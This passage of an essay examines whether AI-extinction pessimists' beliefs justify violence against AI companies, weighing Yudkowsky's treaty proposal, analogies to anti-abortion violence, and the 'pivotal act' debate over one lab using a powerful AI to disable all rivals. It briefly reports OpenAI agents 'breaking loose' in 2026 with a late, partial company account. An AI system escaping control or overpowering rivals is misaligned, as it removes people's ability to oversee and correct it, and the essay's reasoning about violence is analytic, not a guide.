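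A more serious difficulty is that the TIME article was about countries outside the agreement. Shapira debated this with John Alioto, an AI engineer, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* in April 2026. Shapira argued that an airstrike is only one possible outcome of the policy, and happens only if a country breaks the treaty. He thought it misleading to describe the whole policy by that outcome. Alioto asked about a data centre under the Kremlin, if Russia had never signed. A country cannot break a treaty it never joined. Alioto also objected that Yudkowsky had made no exception for allies or for people who work in data centres, and thought violent language would lose pessimists their audience whatever it meant. He wanted them to be like Carl Sagan, the astronomer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and not like the Weather Underground, the American radicals who planted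 bombs. His point about tone is fair, but the nuclear arsenals Sagan opposed shrank largely through agreements between governments, which is what Yudkowsky recommends.

### Whether the treaty is itself a gamble

Bombing a nuclear-armed country that never agreed to the ban looks rather like a desperate gamble. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, a forum discussion of the TIME article, one reader thought the plan made sense for someone 99% sure of doom but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like the reader, put the chance below 20%.

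A rough calculation partly supports the reader's view. Suppose that a rogue project has a 10% chance of producing a superintelligence, that an airstrike would certainly stop it, and that a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people. Someone who thinks a superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone expects the project to kill 160 million people on average, so the strike is worthwhile only if its chance of starting a nuclear war is below 4%. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99.5%, the limit is about 20%. Both limits are plausible, but they are low enough that misjudging Russia's response could make the strike a mistake. The reader may be wrong, though, to assume that a strike would very probably lead to nuclear war. Others in the discussion pointed to Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, neither of which led to a war.

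The strikes on Iraq and Syria are weaker precedents than they look. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and as one participant noted, nobody was proposing to bomb Russia over its actual conduct. A commenter on the TIME article agreed with Israel's decision to strike Iraq but pointed out that the strike was not lawful and that no treaty had authorised it. The UN Security Council condemned it. Yudkowsky called a threat against non-signatories extraordinary, described the policy as a last resort, and did not expect anyone to adopt it.

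The treaty adds a warning, so that governments know exactly what will bring an attack and can avoid it. Yudkowsky blames vagueness for several wars, and says that Hitler misread Britain's polite diplomatic language over Poland as conciliatory. A reader corrected him, saying that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself that Britain was bluffing and fed Hitler translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If so, plainer words might have changed nothing, because Hitler did not believe the threat. A nuclear power told to close a data centre would also have a strong reason to refuse, because giving in would invite further demands.

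MIRI's 2025 draft is more cautious than the article. It would allow military action only in an emergency or after other measures had failed, and anyone who used force would have to explain it publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the dangerous work stopped. An executive council would then review whether the force had been necessary and proportionate. But the council would at first consist of the United States and China, the countries most likely to carry out a strike. The review would also depend on intelligence, and faulty intelligence has led governments to go to war over weapons that did not exist.

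Given most people's estimates of the probability of doom, a strike on a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would be reckless, and probably unlawful. Pessimists who support it accept at least one desperate gamble. To defend their position, they have to argue that the threat of a strike would make carrying it out unnecessary, and that governments acting openly make fewer mistakes than individuals acting on their own theories. That argument is plausible, but weaker than the claim that the treaty is ordinary law enforcement.

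### What a delay is worth

Several of Yudkowsky's readers objected that he dismissed delay too quickly. They argued that if Google's AI work stopped while Google was winning the race, the world might gain months to pass laws or make progress on alignment. Yudkowsky can hardly call that time worthless, because his treaty would also gain time. MIRI's team wrote that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. They also admitted that the treaty could eventually fail, for instance if a signatory ran a secret project.

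Suppose there is some small chance each year that governments agree on a treaty or that researchers find a safety method that works. An act that slows AI by 5% gives them about 5% more time, which raises the total chance of success by about 5% in relative terms. If the act also makes success 5% less likely in each year, the gain disappears. This is true whether the yearly chance is one in ten or one in a thousand, so the act is no more worthwhile for a more desperate pessimist. If research speed follows the square root of the number of researchers, an act that cuts their number by 5% slows AI by only about 2.5%, so it helps only if it lowers the yearly chance of success by less than about 2.5%.

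The objection does support lawful delay. One reader argued that local bans add up, make the idea familiar and encourage other places to follow, so they can raise the chance of a treaty and allow more time for it. Another replied that this depends on whether the effort builds a coalition, and that political violence makes building one harder. Yudkowsky was probably too harsh on local bans in his essay, since politicians had improved their proposed national ban by taking his advice.

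### People who are hard to replace

The most direct objection to the idea that AI developers are replaceable came from a reader who thought the leading researchers and companies were special, since Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk had spent enormous sums without catching up. The reader also claimed that only the United States was racing, so slowing its companies would change everything. Someone replied that China was investing heavily and was perhaps a year or two behind, so stopping the American companies would delay extinction by about that long.

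Some people clearly speed up the field, so the question is by how much. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress in efficiency. It is hard to think of a bigger single idea in recent AI. If nobody had invented it or found a substitute, the field would have been about two years behind. Losing a typical researcher or executive would delay it far less. People are not perfectly replaceable, but that falls well short of showing that the field depends on any of them.

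Others suggested that an attacker might not care whether the target could be replaced, because the aim would be to frighten everyone else working on AI. But the attack would have to frighten every company and government with an interest in AI, including those with armies to protect their laboratories. One reader thought violence was more likely to weaken the safety teams inside AI companies than to slow the companies down. The evidence for that was thin, but nobody offered better evidence for the opposite.

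### When the state breaks its own rules

Yudkowsky limits his claim about lawful force to well-run states, and some readers thought this limit conceded too much. One cited the English Civil War. When Parliament took up arms against Charles I, it did not need the king's permission, and its claim to be in the right rested on its loyalty to rules that the Crown was breaking. On this view, following predictable rules makes force legitimate, and the state may be the side that does not follow them. The reader also expected people with no legal remedy to defend themselves, and did not hope that sane people would refrain from acting against those who seemed to be trying to kill everyone.

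A reader in Russia raised a similar doubt for a different reason. The reader wrote that Russian laws on fraud and extremism are so broad that everybody breaks some of them, which means the state can punish whomever it likes and nobody can avoid violence by obeying the law.

Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this in 2023, when he wrote that lawful force is not always right and that one can make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. The Civil War example therefore undermines any simple rule that the state is always the lawful side, but it gives little support to a lone attacker. Parliament could raise taxes and armies, and it sought power over one kingdom, whereas a ban on superintelligence has to bind every country at once. The Russian reader reported that dissidents had long rejected violence for the practical reason that the regime was better at it than they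 were. The same reader thought an AI ban might work no worse in Russia than elsewhere, because technology companies had obeyed a government order to block customers who hid their internet traffic.

Another reader asked what should happen if big technology companies bought off lawmakers and no legal action followed. The answer in the thread was that if governments treat AI as a military priority, anyone who fights them over it will have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, which is much harder than winning a vote. That is surely right, but it may not reassure someone who expects to lose the vote.

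### If it would work

The argument applies only to unlawful violence that would fail, so it gives no reason to refuse an act that would succeed. Yudkowsky chose it partly to reach readers who would not be convinced that pessimists are decent people with morals. He wrote that "it would not work" is an answer for everybody. When people on Twitter asked whether he thought terrorism would be worth it if it did work, he said he had never claimed that and linked to his 2008 essay on why the ends do not justify the means among humans.

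This argument made one sympathetic reader uneasy. The reader wrote that when people hear a long argument that terrorism is ineffective, they notice that the speaker has not simply called it wrong, and begin to wonder what else the speaker might talk themselves into. Yet the reader was not sure how to prove that ordinary goodness still applies at the end of the world. Others in AI safety said plainly that trying to murder Altman was evil for the usual reasons, but admitted that saying so was unlikely to persuade anyone considering it.

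AI projects are replaceable because the industry has several strong competitors in more than one country, all buying the same chips, but that could change. If a single secret project were years ahead of everyone else, stopping it might delay AI by years instead of weeks, and the case would look much more like the ferry in Norway.

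## The charge that pessimists do not act on what they believe

Many critics find these reasons for restraint hard to believe. They think that anyone who really expected AI companies to kill everyone would take drastic action, and they said so loudly after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. Some conclude that pessimists do not believe their own estimates. Others think the pessimists are sincere, but that their belief is dangerous to spread because it leads to violence. A few radicals share the belief and accept the violence. These groups disagree about almost everything else, but they all assume that a high estimate of doom leads to drastic action. Philosophers had already examined that assumption in the dispute over abortion.

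### The best case for drastic action

The critics' best argument starts from the ordinary view that people may use force to defend others, and it doesn't require calculating expected lives. The philosopher Jason Brennan set it out in *Abortion and Killing in Defense of Others* (2015). He does not think early abortion is murder, but he asks what would follow if it were. Common law lets a person use reasonable force to protect a stranger from immediate danger when the force is necessary. The danger need not be seconds away. If a kidnapper plans to kill a prisoner in six days, a rescuer may act today. Brennan concludes that if abortion really were murder, and no peaceful method could stop it, there would be a strong presumptive case for the attacks that most abortion opponents condemn. He thinks objections such as "it probably won't work" at best restate the rule that force must be necessary.

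Williams (2022), in *On anti-abortion violence*, imagines a country where lightly guarded camps kill young children and every peaceful attempt to close them has failed. Very few people would say that a resistance movement there must not use force. Williams argues that people who believe a fetus has the same right to life as a child have great trouble explaining why their own situation is different.

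If the argument works for abortion, it seems to work even better for a technology that threatens 8 billion people. Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), quotes a critic who thought it "not coherent" to say that Altman will probably cause human extinction and that nobody may stop him by force. A columnist made a weaker version of the case in Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, blaming the utilitarian ethics that many AI safety advocates hold. That version doesn't apply to pessimists who aren't utilitarians. The argument from defending others is harder to reject, because nearly everyone accepts some form of it, and even Nozick's side constraint allows force against a threat.

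The comparison with AI still fails for two reasons. In Williams's example, closing one camp saves the children inside it even if the other camps stay open, whereas closing one AI company saves nobody if a rival builds the same system a little later. Williams also stipulates that peaceful means have failed, but the campaign for a halt treaty has barely begun. So by Brennan's own rule, an attack on an AI company would not count as justified defence, because it would not protect anyone and other means remain.

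Some abortion opponents defend their own restraint in this way. The Gospel Coalition's *You Asked* argues that killing abortion providers fails just war theory's requirement of a reasonable hope of success. Someone who accepts this argument can consistently believe that abortion is murder and condemn the killings.

Williams finds that defence unconvincing. He says that if isolated attacks fail because other clinics take over the work, this only suggests that the attackers would need to act on a larger scale. He adds that worrying about bad publicity is an objection to getting caught, not to violence. His point about publicity also applies to AI, but his point about scale transfers less easily, because only governments could stop every AI project by force, and pessimists are already asking them to.

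The step from belief to violence can also look more obvious in the abstract than in a particular case. At the end of their debate, Shapira told Alioto that the writer Sarah Haider had said she would call for violence, or at least condone it, if she had a high doom estimate. Alioto called the argument "absolutely valid". When Shapira explained that he meant condoning the attack on Altman's home, Alioto rejected it categorically. He may have misunderstood the question at first, because the two men had spent an hour discussing air strikes by governments. He argued that people are not responsible for what others with the same beliefs do but, as Shapira pointed out, this does not explain why a pessimist should not approve of the attack.

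### Restraint as evidence of disbelief

Mowshowitz collected many examples of the claim that peaceful pessimists must be insincere. One person told them to have the courage of their convictions, and another called them cowards who believed in nothing. He thinks the charge is a trap, because critics can treat pessimists as dangers to be stopped if they support violence and as frauds to be ignored if they reject it.

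Staying peaceful is good evidence of disbelief only if sincere believers usually turn violent. Suppose a listener thinks a pessimist is 50% likely to be sincere, and that one sincere pessimist in a thousand would commit a violent act, while insincere ones never would. Learning that the pessimist has stayed peaceful should lower that estimate by about 0.025 percentage points. It would fall to 10% only if nearly nine in ten sincere pessimists would commit such an act.

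People in other movements also rarely turn to violence, even when they believe the stakes are enormous. The LessWrong post *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo?* asked why violence against AI companies was taboo when it seemed to be the logical conclusion of Yudkowsky's worldview. One reply put the same question about ethical vegans, who think factory farming is an enormous wrong but almost never attack farmers. According to a 2021 review in the London Review of Books, Andreas Malm opens *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* with a remark from 2007 that terrorism had been strikingly absent from the climate movement, and he sees a paradox in the movement's insistence on non-violence when the crisis is so urgent. People who feared nuclear war in 1945 did not attack uranium companies either.

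Williams thinks many people have not noticed what their moral views imply. For at least some of these people, that is a more plausible explanation than the one a critic could give, that none of them really believe what they say. By the critic's reasoning, hardly anyone believes anything alarming, and the charge is no longer about AI.

The charge also applies to optimists. About 60 million people die each year. Someone who thinks superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths should expect a five-year halt to lead to 150 million more deaths, close to the 160 million lives at stake in the gambler's argument. Mowshowitz reports that some enthusiasts call people who delay AI murderers and have threatened them. Most enthusiasts do neither, and nobody takes this as proof that they secretly doubt AI will cure diseases. If sincerely believing that millions of lives were at stake justified violence,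 it would justify violence by both sides. One LessWrong reply argued that people who advocate violence are telling their opponents that it is acceptable to target them too.

Lawful sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity, because they make sense on the pessimists' own view. Soares has stopped saving for retirement, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The most pointed jibe Mowshowitz collected mocked pessimists for condemning attacks on researchers while paying AI companies $200 a month for their products. It is fair to ask pessimists about that spending, although a subscription could also help someone study the systems they fear.

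### The headline test

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky answers the charge by asking his opponents whether a headline about his arrest for attacking an AI company would convince them that AI had stopped for good. If it would not, they have no reason to expect him to attack one, whatever he believes about extinction. His argument depends on what an attack would change, not on how desperate the attacker feels.

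As it stands, though, the test rules out too much. Nobody who read that Yudkowsky had published a book would conclude that AI had been stopped either, yet he published one. He needs to add that a book can help build the coalition a treaty requires, while an attack drives people away from it. He does believe this, and says violence has already harmed his cause. But his argument then depends largely on that political claim, which the imagined headline does not prove.

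Critics also complain that the answer never says violence is wrong. One accused a pessimist of having already called it moral to use nuclear weapons on other countries to stop superintelligence. This critic wrote that the only logical reason left for avoiding smaller forms of violence was that they were less effective, so the pessimist's views justified violence of any kind. Mowshowitz calls this sort of inference "perhaps the worst argument of all". He wrote that an attack would be immoral even if it worked. He thinks people talk about effectiveness because it isn't obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees about the morality. He compares the critics to someone who asks a partner, "would you still love me if I was a worm?", and is then angry at having had to ask.

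Mowshowitz is right about the logic. A person who gives one sufficient reason for not doing something has not denied having others, and Yudkowsky had published his moral reasons in 2008. But critics can fairly ask which reason would be left if the practical one failed. The blogger nablatheta separates the reasons in *Terrorism is bad actually*. Beyond the ordinary moral objection, nablatheta argues that civilisation depends on people settling disputes with words, and that terrorism usually fails, largely because the public punishes it to protect that principle. On this account, attacks backfire because most people think they are wrong, so the practical reason depends partly on the moral one.

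One reader replied that the moral objection is the only real reason, and that people in AI safety don't attack data centres because they don't like violence. This is probably close to the truth about their motives, and it is a good answer to anyone who suspects them of waiting for a plan that works.

Another reader raised the harder case of someone who thinks that a treaty is hopeless and superintelligence is very close. Violence might not change the ending, the reader wrote, but perhaps it could buy "a month or two of normalcy for your loved ones". The headline test is of little use here, because this person does not expect to stop AI. A single attack would be very unlikely to gain a month, and it might lose one. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that leaders who feared for their lives would probably hurry to deploy their systems. Still, nobody can show that every conceivable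 attack would fail to gain any time, so this person needs a moral reason to refuse. The reader saw honour in refusing, but thought it required extra steps that worry about AI does not supply.

The critics are in effect asking pessimists to say that violence would be wrong even if it were certain to save everyone. Few people would say that about violence in general. When Mowshowitz wrote that political violence is never acceptable, a commenter objected that most states were founded on it. Most people who think about Williams's camps approve of force there because it would save the children, and would think differently if it saved nobody. A pessimist who rejects violence partly because they expect it to fail is reasoning the same way.

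### Whether the warning is too dangerous to give

After the Altman attack, *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (RealClearMarkets, 2026) blamed pessimists so convinced of disaster that they had turned to violence. The Dossier columnist conceded that the best-known pessimists had condemned the attack, apparently sincerely, but thought they had built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". The columnist asked what they would do if coalitions failed and democracy proved too slow, and claimed that none of them had answered.

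One of Yudkowsky's readers did give an answer for the case where the law refuses to act: "From Eliezer's perspective, extinction", with a hope for some dignity. That is bleak, but it answers the question. If attacking one company cannot stop AI while governments are still listening, it cannot stop AI after they have refused.

Yudkowsky also mocks a cruder argument, that extinction must be impossible because belief in it might lead someone to violence. He imagines the laws of physics checking every event in advance to make sure nobody could use it to justify an attack. Williams's paper helps explain why the argument is tempting. He treats the wrongness of anti-abortion violence as a nearly fixed point, and counts it against a moral theory if it implies that such violence is justified. Many philosophers accept this method for testing moral theories, but it cannot test a claim about what a machine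 will do. Someone who is sure that violence is wrong, and finds that a high estimate of extinction risk seems to justify it, should look for the mistake in the moral reasoning that leads from the estimate to violence.

This reply defends the truth of the belief, but a true belief can still be dangerous to spread. Alioto complained that Shapira could trace a path from today's AI to the end of the world, yet could not see how talk of air strikes might lead to an attack on someone's house. The criticism is fair because people who forecast the effects of a technology that does not exist yet ought to be able to forecast some effects of their own words. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that toning down the language would help reduce such violence.

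Mowshowitz agrees in part. He asks pessimists to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought attacks on themselves, even when they think these claims are accurate. But he defends "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a statement about cause and effect. He also reports that someone at the White House tried to treat talk about the logical consequences of superintelligence as incitement. His distinction is sensible, although a frightened reader could quickly go from believing the causal claim to thinking of developers as murderers.

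Asking pessimists to stop giving the warning at all would do much more harm. Governments will not sign a treaty against a danger that nobody mentions, so if the pessimists are right, their silence would remove the best remaining chance of survival. If they are wrong, silence would make it harder for anyone to show them why. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders have to ask their followers to behave, and says that they already do so. He does not think any movement can get every follower to comply, because some people in any large population are mentally ill.

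A ban on the warning would also apply to the industry. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", according to Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*. He later signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. After the attack, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, complained that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible". The Gizmodo writer thinks executives' warnings were partly a sales tactic. If so, they are harder to excuse than the pessimists' warnings, and they reached at least as many people.

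### The few who accept the conclusion

People who sincerely argue that pessimists should use violence are hard to find. One person who answered the LessWrong question had only heard the argument attributed to somebody else. The man accused of the Altman attack may be an exception. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he had written online, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He posted in a chat server linked to PauseAI, a campaign group, which says he had no formal role and condemns the attack. His messages show that he feared extinction, but not whether the fear led him to violence or gave a purpose to someone already drawn to it.

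A radical who reasons this way agrees with the pessimists about how likely doom is and with their harshest critics about what that implies. Yudkowsky warned young sympathisers about those critics, because some AI enthusiasts were openly taunting pessimists for not being violent. He argued that people only taunt an opponent into a fight when they expect to gain from it, and that these enthusiasts would be afraid to suggest violence if they thought it would really stop AI. This is good advice about taunts but weak evidence that violence would fail, because the people posting them may have only wanted to insult someone and have no special knowledge of what an attack would do. A reader also pointed out that one of the posts Yudkowsky quoted was a joke meant to make the same point as his essay.

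*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* is addressed to pessimists who care only about results. It argues that however bad things are, they can get worse, and that a rise in the chance of doom from 98% to 99% would be a catastrophe because it would halve humanity's remaining chance of survival and lose 80 million lives in expectation.

One commenter on a post arguing against violence objected that supporters of terrorism will not turn up to correct its mistakes, so its arguments face no real test. The author agreed. Two AI systems had checked the post for mistakes, and one suggested setting out the strongest case for violence, but the author refused for fear that someone would quote it out of context. Near-unanimous public rejection of violence is therefore weaker evidence for the arguments than it seems. However, the pessimists' opponents have a strong incentive to show that violence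 follows from the belief, and can say so without seeming to recommend it. Their best argument, that violence is justified in defence of others, still fails unless the attack would actually protect someone.

The critics are right that most of the pessimists' reasons depend on facts that could have been different. For each reason, the table gives the premise of the gambler's argument that it contradicts and whether it would still rule out an otherwise wrongful act that was certain to save humanity.

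| Reason for restraint | Premise it denies | Would it still forbid an act certain to succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising the log-odds of survival | The act raises the odds and costs no better chance | No, because the act could not lower the odds |
| Doubt about the doom estimate | The estimate is right | No, unless the act did more harm than the smaller risk justified |
| Distrust of one's own judgement | The estimate is right and the act would work | In practice yes, because the feeling of certainty could be a mistake |
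| An absolute side constraint | No moral rule forbids the act | Yes, if its victims pose no threat |
| Threshold deontology | No moral rule forbids the act | No, because extinction passes any plausible threshold |
| Unlawful force would not stop AI | The act raises the odds | No |
| Damage to other people's safety work | The act costs no better chance | No, because humanity would already be safe |

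## The dispute over building a powerful AI to stop everyone else's

Pessimists who agree that nobody should attack an AI company have disagreed about whether one of those companies should disable all the others. This "pivotal act" would require an AI strong enough to overpower every rival, and nobody knows how to make such an AI trustworthy, so a company that tried it would be taking a desperate gamble with everyone's life. In 2022, some of the best-known pessimists still thought survival would probably depend on somebody doing something like this.

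### The case for acting first

Yudkowsky made the case in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, would kill everyone. He argued that humanity could not just decide against building it, because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI, were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better methods. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. If the big companies all held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

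Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that building a safe but weak AI would not help. A sponge is very safe, he wrote, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The first careful team would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something large enough to keep everyone else from finishing theirs. His usual example was "burn all GPUs", which slightly overestimated the power that the real act would take. He said that he did not advocate this, and that sending tiny machines to hunt down every chip would be needlessly hard to do safely. He wanted an example he could disown because, he admitted, every pivotal act he knew of was too extreme for polite discussion.

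Yudkowsky denied that any AI weak enough to be safe could stop others from building a powerful one. He argued that an AI able to burn all GPUs could also kill everyone, so its builders would have to rely on its design to prevent that, as nuclear reactor operators rely on a reactor's design to prevent a meltdown. They could not rehearse, because people would notice a failed attempt.

He then said he would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. An AI with a 49% chance of killing everyone would meet that standard, and it would cause about 3.9 billion deaths in expectation. Someone who puts the chance of extinction without that AI at 99.5% already expects nearly 8 billion deaths, so using it would roughly halve the expected deaths. Someone who puts that chance at 10% expects 0.8 billion deaths, so using the AI would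 increase them about fivefold.

Yudkowsky did not expect a company to face this choice at a 49% risk, though. He thought nearly all the difficulty was in getting from certain death to any real chance of survivors, and that a team that managed this could bring the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

### How the same person could reject other schemes

Yudkowsky's willingness to accept those odds is more consistent with telling others not to break the rules than it looks. He believed that people could not stop all AGI projects by themselves. That is why he thought an AI would have to do it, and why he later argued that attacks on AI companies achieve nothing. He also asked for "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI would not kill everyone. The schemes he rejected had no such grounds, only the thought that everyone would die otherwise.

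The usual meaning of "pivotal act" also helps Yudkowsky. A commenter on *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, after checking with him, rewrote a reference page so that the term covered only good acts that change the whole situation, which excludes a deployment that kills everyone. But a team cannot know beforehand which kind of act its own will be, and its members would be about to gain control of the world's computing power. In 2008, Yudkowsky had warned people in that position to distrust their sense that they were an exception.

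### Harm from the plan itself

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had criticised the idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that if one group built a safe AGI and the world let other projects continue, one of those would probably build an unsafe one. But he did not accept that the first group should shut the others down by force. At least a dozen people had seriously told him that it should. Others had joked about melting chip factories, and he was unsure whether they meant it.

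His main objection was that the harm starts years before anyone has the AI. A company that plans to hack its rivals, destroy their hardware or threaten them has to hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it. As the company grows, new employees with ordinary opinions will look like possible traitors. Some staff will leave and take their knowledge of the plan to competitors, who will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will take more risks to win. If the company gets its powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it at once, before anyone can stop them.

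Critch offered these as predictions, without giving examples. He said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not appear to hold such plans, so there was little to observe. They have still raced hard since then, which suggests that competition can be dangerous even without a plan for conquest, though fear of being disabled would presumably make it worse.

He thought humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to do it. Long before a company had AGI, he argued, it would probably have other surprising systems. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and the outsiders could then help to regulate everyone. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that humanity could change course through many acts by many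 people and institutions, which would take more coordination than a single act but less extreme risk-taking.

A commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter wrote that people who think the United Nations can be persuaded already oppose pivotal acts, and that those who favour such acts do so because they expect persuasion to fail. Another commenter thought that the two approaches trade off against each other, because a company with more political support can get by with a weaker AI, which is easier to align and test.

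AI companies' conduct in 2026 gives Critch some support. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, Anthropic found by March that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In April it announced Project Glasswing to try to head off the cybersecurity crisis such models could cause. So a company with a model suited to sabotage told outsiders about the danger. OpenAI was slower. Its agents began breaking loose in May, but the company gave no account until the end of July, when it gave a partial one, and the public learned in August that the facts were much worse. So evidence does reach outsiders, but a company may release it late, and its rivals can keep building in the meantime.

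### Christiano's objections

Later in June, Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, writing that the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "seems misguided". He argued that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several less dramatic ways, none of which has to be decisive. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and use up the resources that such an AI might otherwise seize to grow explosively.

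Yudkowsky answered this in his list, writing that it would be "cool" if an AI improved public debate by posting well-informed arguments on Twitter, but that another laboratory would still destroy the world six months later. The disagreement is partly about timing. Christiano expects AI systems to become very useful for alignment research well before they become catastrophically dangerous. He also expects people to be able to check the results, because in nearly every field it is much easier to verify work than to produce it. If he is right, alignment research would make a lot of progress in those six months. If AI systems become useful and lethal at about the same time, weaker systems would not be useful enough to help a careful team.

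Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had misjudged what a pivotal act would look like to everyone else. Under the plan, a company gains overwhelming power and uses it only to restrict powerful computers. But that power would also let the company dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how difficult a covert takeover would be, how strongly governments would respond, and how "toxic" such a plan is. He argued that preferring it to ordinary policy work requires extreme confidence about politics, and that Yudkowsky did not seem to know enough about government to justify that confidence.

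*Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes replacing the term "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", partly because the new term leaves open what form the defence takes. This is an improvement, since the new term would cover a shared system run by several governments. But somebody still has to solve the technical problem of aligning an AI strong enough to provide the defence.

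### Who would decide the future

Soares addressed the worry about power in October 2022, in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*. He thought a small group would probably have to carry out a pivotal act, although the title sounds like a warning against such acts. He would have preferred a healthy worldwide collaboration, but since there wasn't one, the job would fall to "whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero".

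Soares opposed letting a group that used AI to end the immediate danger go on to decide how the future should look. He asked readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their moral code for all time two thousand years ago. He thought the group should only end the danger, then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress, and humanity could take as long as it needed. He was fairly confident that such a group would give up its power, because every serious alignment researcher he knew of was trying to avoid imposing their own values, and anyone able to solve alignment would need unusual competence and good sense.

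This reassurance is weaker than the rest of his argument. Skill at a technical problem does not show that a person will give up control of the world, and a researcher is not an independent judge of his colleagues. Even if Soares was right about them, foreign governments could not confirm it before losing their computers, so Christiano's prediction of how they would react still applies.

In the comments, Rob Bensinger of MIRI debated the alternative with a reader who favoured agreements between states. Bensinger thought that most hopes for governance needed about fifty years of warnings and slow consensus, while humanity might have only one year or five between the first human-level systems and far stronger ones. The reader replied with examples from arms control. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and countries signed one in 1972, while New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty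 between the United States and Russia, took about two years. The reader concluded that two powers can agree on limits and inspections in less than five years. Those examples cover only the negotiations, which can be quick once governments want a deal, and leave out the time governments take to reach that point.

### A lead of six months

Suppose Lab A has an AI powerful enough to disable every rival's chips. Its staff think there is a 20% chance that the AI will do only what they ask, and that otherwise it will kill everyone. Lab B is six months behind and less careful, so its AI has only a 5% chance of being safe. If Lab A holds back and nothing else changes, humanity has a 5% chance of surviving. If Lab A uses its AI, and the AI always succeeds when it obeys, the chance is 20%.

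Lab A could instead spend the six months showing governments what its system can do, as Critch recommended. If the governments then halted both projects, the chance of survival might be 90%. Under that estimate, holding back is better whenever the chance of a halt is above about 18%.

That threshold is too high, because the two labs' chances are linked. If Yudkowsky is right that alignment tends to be either almost unsolved or almost solved, Lab A's 20% mostly reflects uncertainty about which is true, and the answer will be much the same for Lab B. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy, in which case Lab A's AI is 90% likely to be safe and Lab B's is 70% likely. If alignment is hard, the chances are 2% for Lab A and zero for Lab B. Acting still gives about a 20% chance of survival, but holding back gives 14% even without a halt, so a 7% chance of a halt is enough to make holding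 back the better choice.

Christiano's doubts about a takeover lower the threshold further. If an obedient AI disabled the rivals only half the time, and a failed attempt changed nothing else, acting would give about 16%. Even that is too high, because a failed attempt to disarm the world's governments would more likely start a war.

| Assumptions | Survival if Lab A acts | Survival if it holds back and no halt comes | Chance of a halt that makes holding back better |
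|---|---|---|---|
| The labs' chances are independent | 20% | 5% | 18% |
| The labs' chances are linked | 20% | 14% | 7% |
| Linked, and the act works half the time | 16% | 14% | 3% |
| Nobody can align such an AI with current methods | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The figures are invented, but in every row Lab A should act if a halt is impossible. So two people can agree about how dangerous the AI is but disagree about the pivotal act because they have different views on what governments would do, as Critch's commenter said.

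The plan would also use up some of the six months. Half a year of careful testing might raise Lab A's 20% to 30%. But if Lab B knows it is about to lose its computers, it will hurry or defend itself, and Lab A will have to act in the first weeks with the system it trusts least.

### MIRI gives up on a technical rescue

MIRI's history explains why its leaders once put more hope in an AI than in governments. Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. By the end of 2020, Soares had written that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI's leaders still had much more hope of using an aligned AI to stop dangerous AI from spreading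 than of getting an international agreement.

In 2023 they reversed that order. They had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than they had expected. By early 2024 MIRI was putting policy and communication ahead of research and working for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, thought such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. One colleague dissented, arguing that MIRI was better at research and could achieve more by persuading the companies' decision-makers than by hoping for major regulation within three years.

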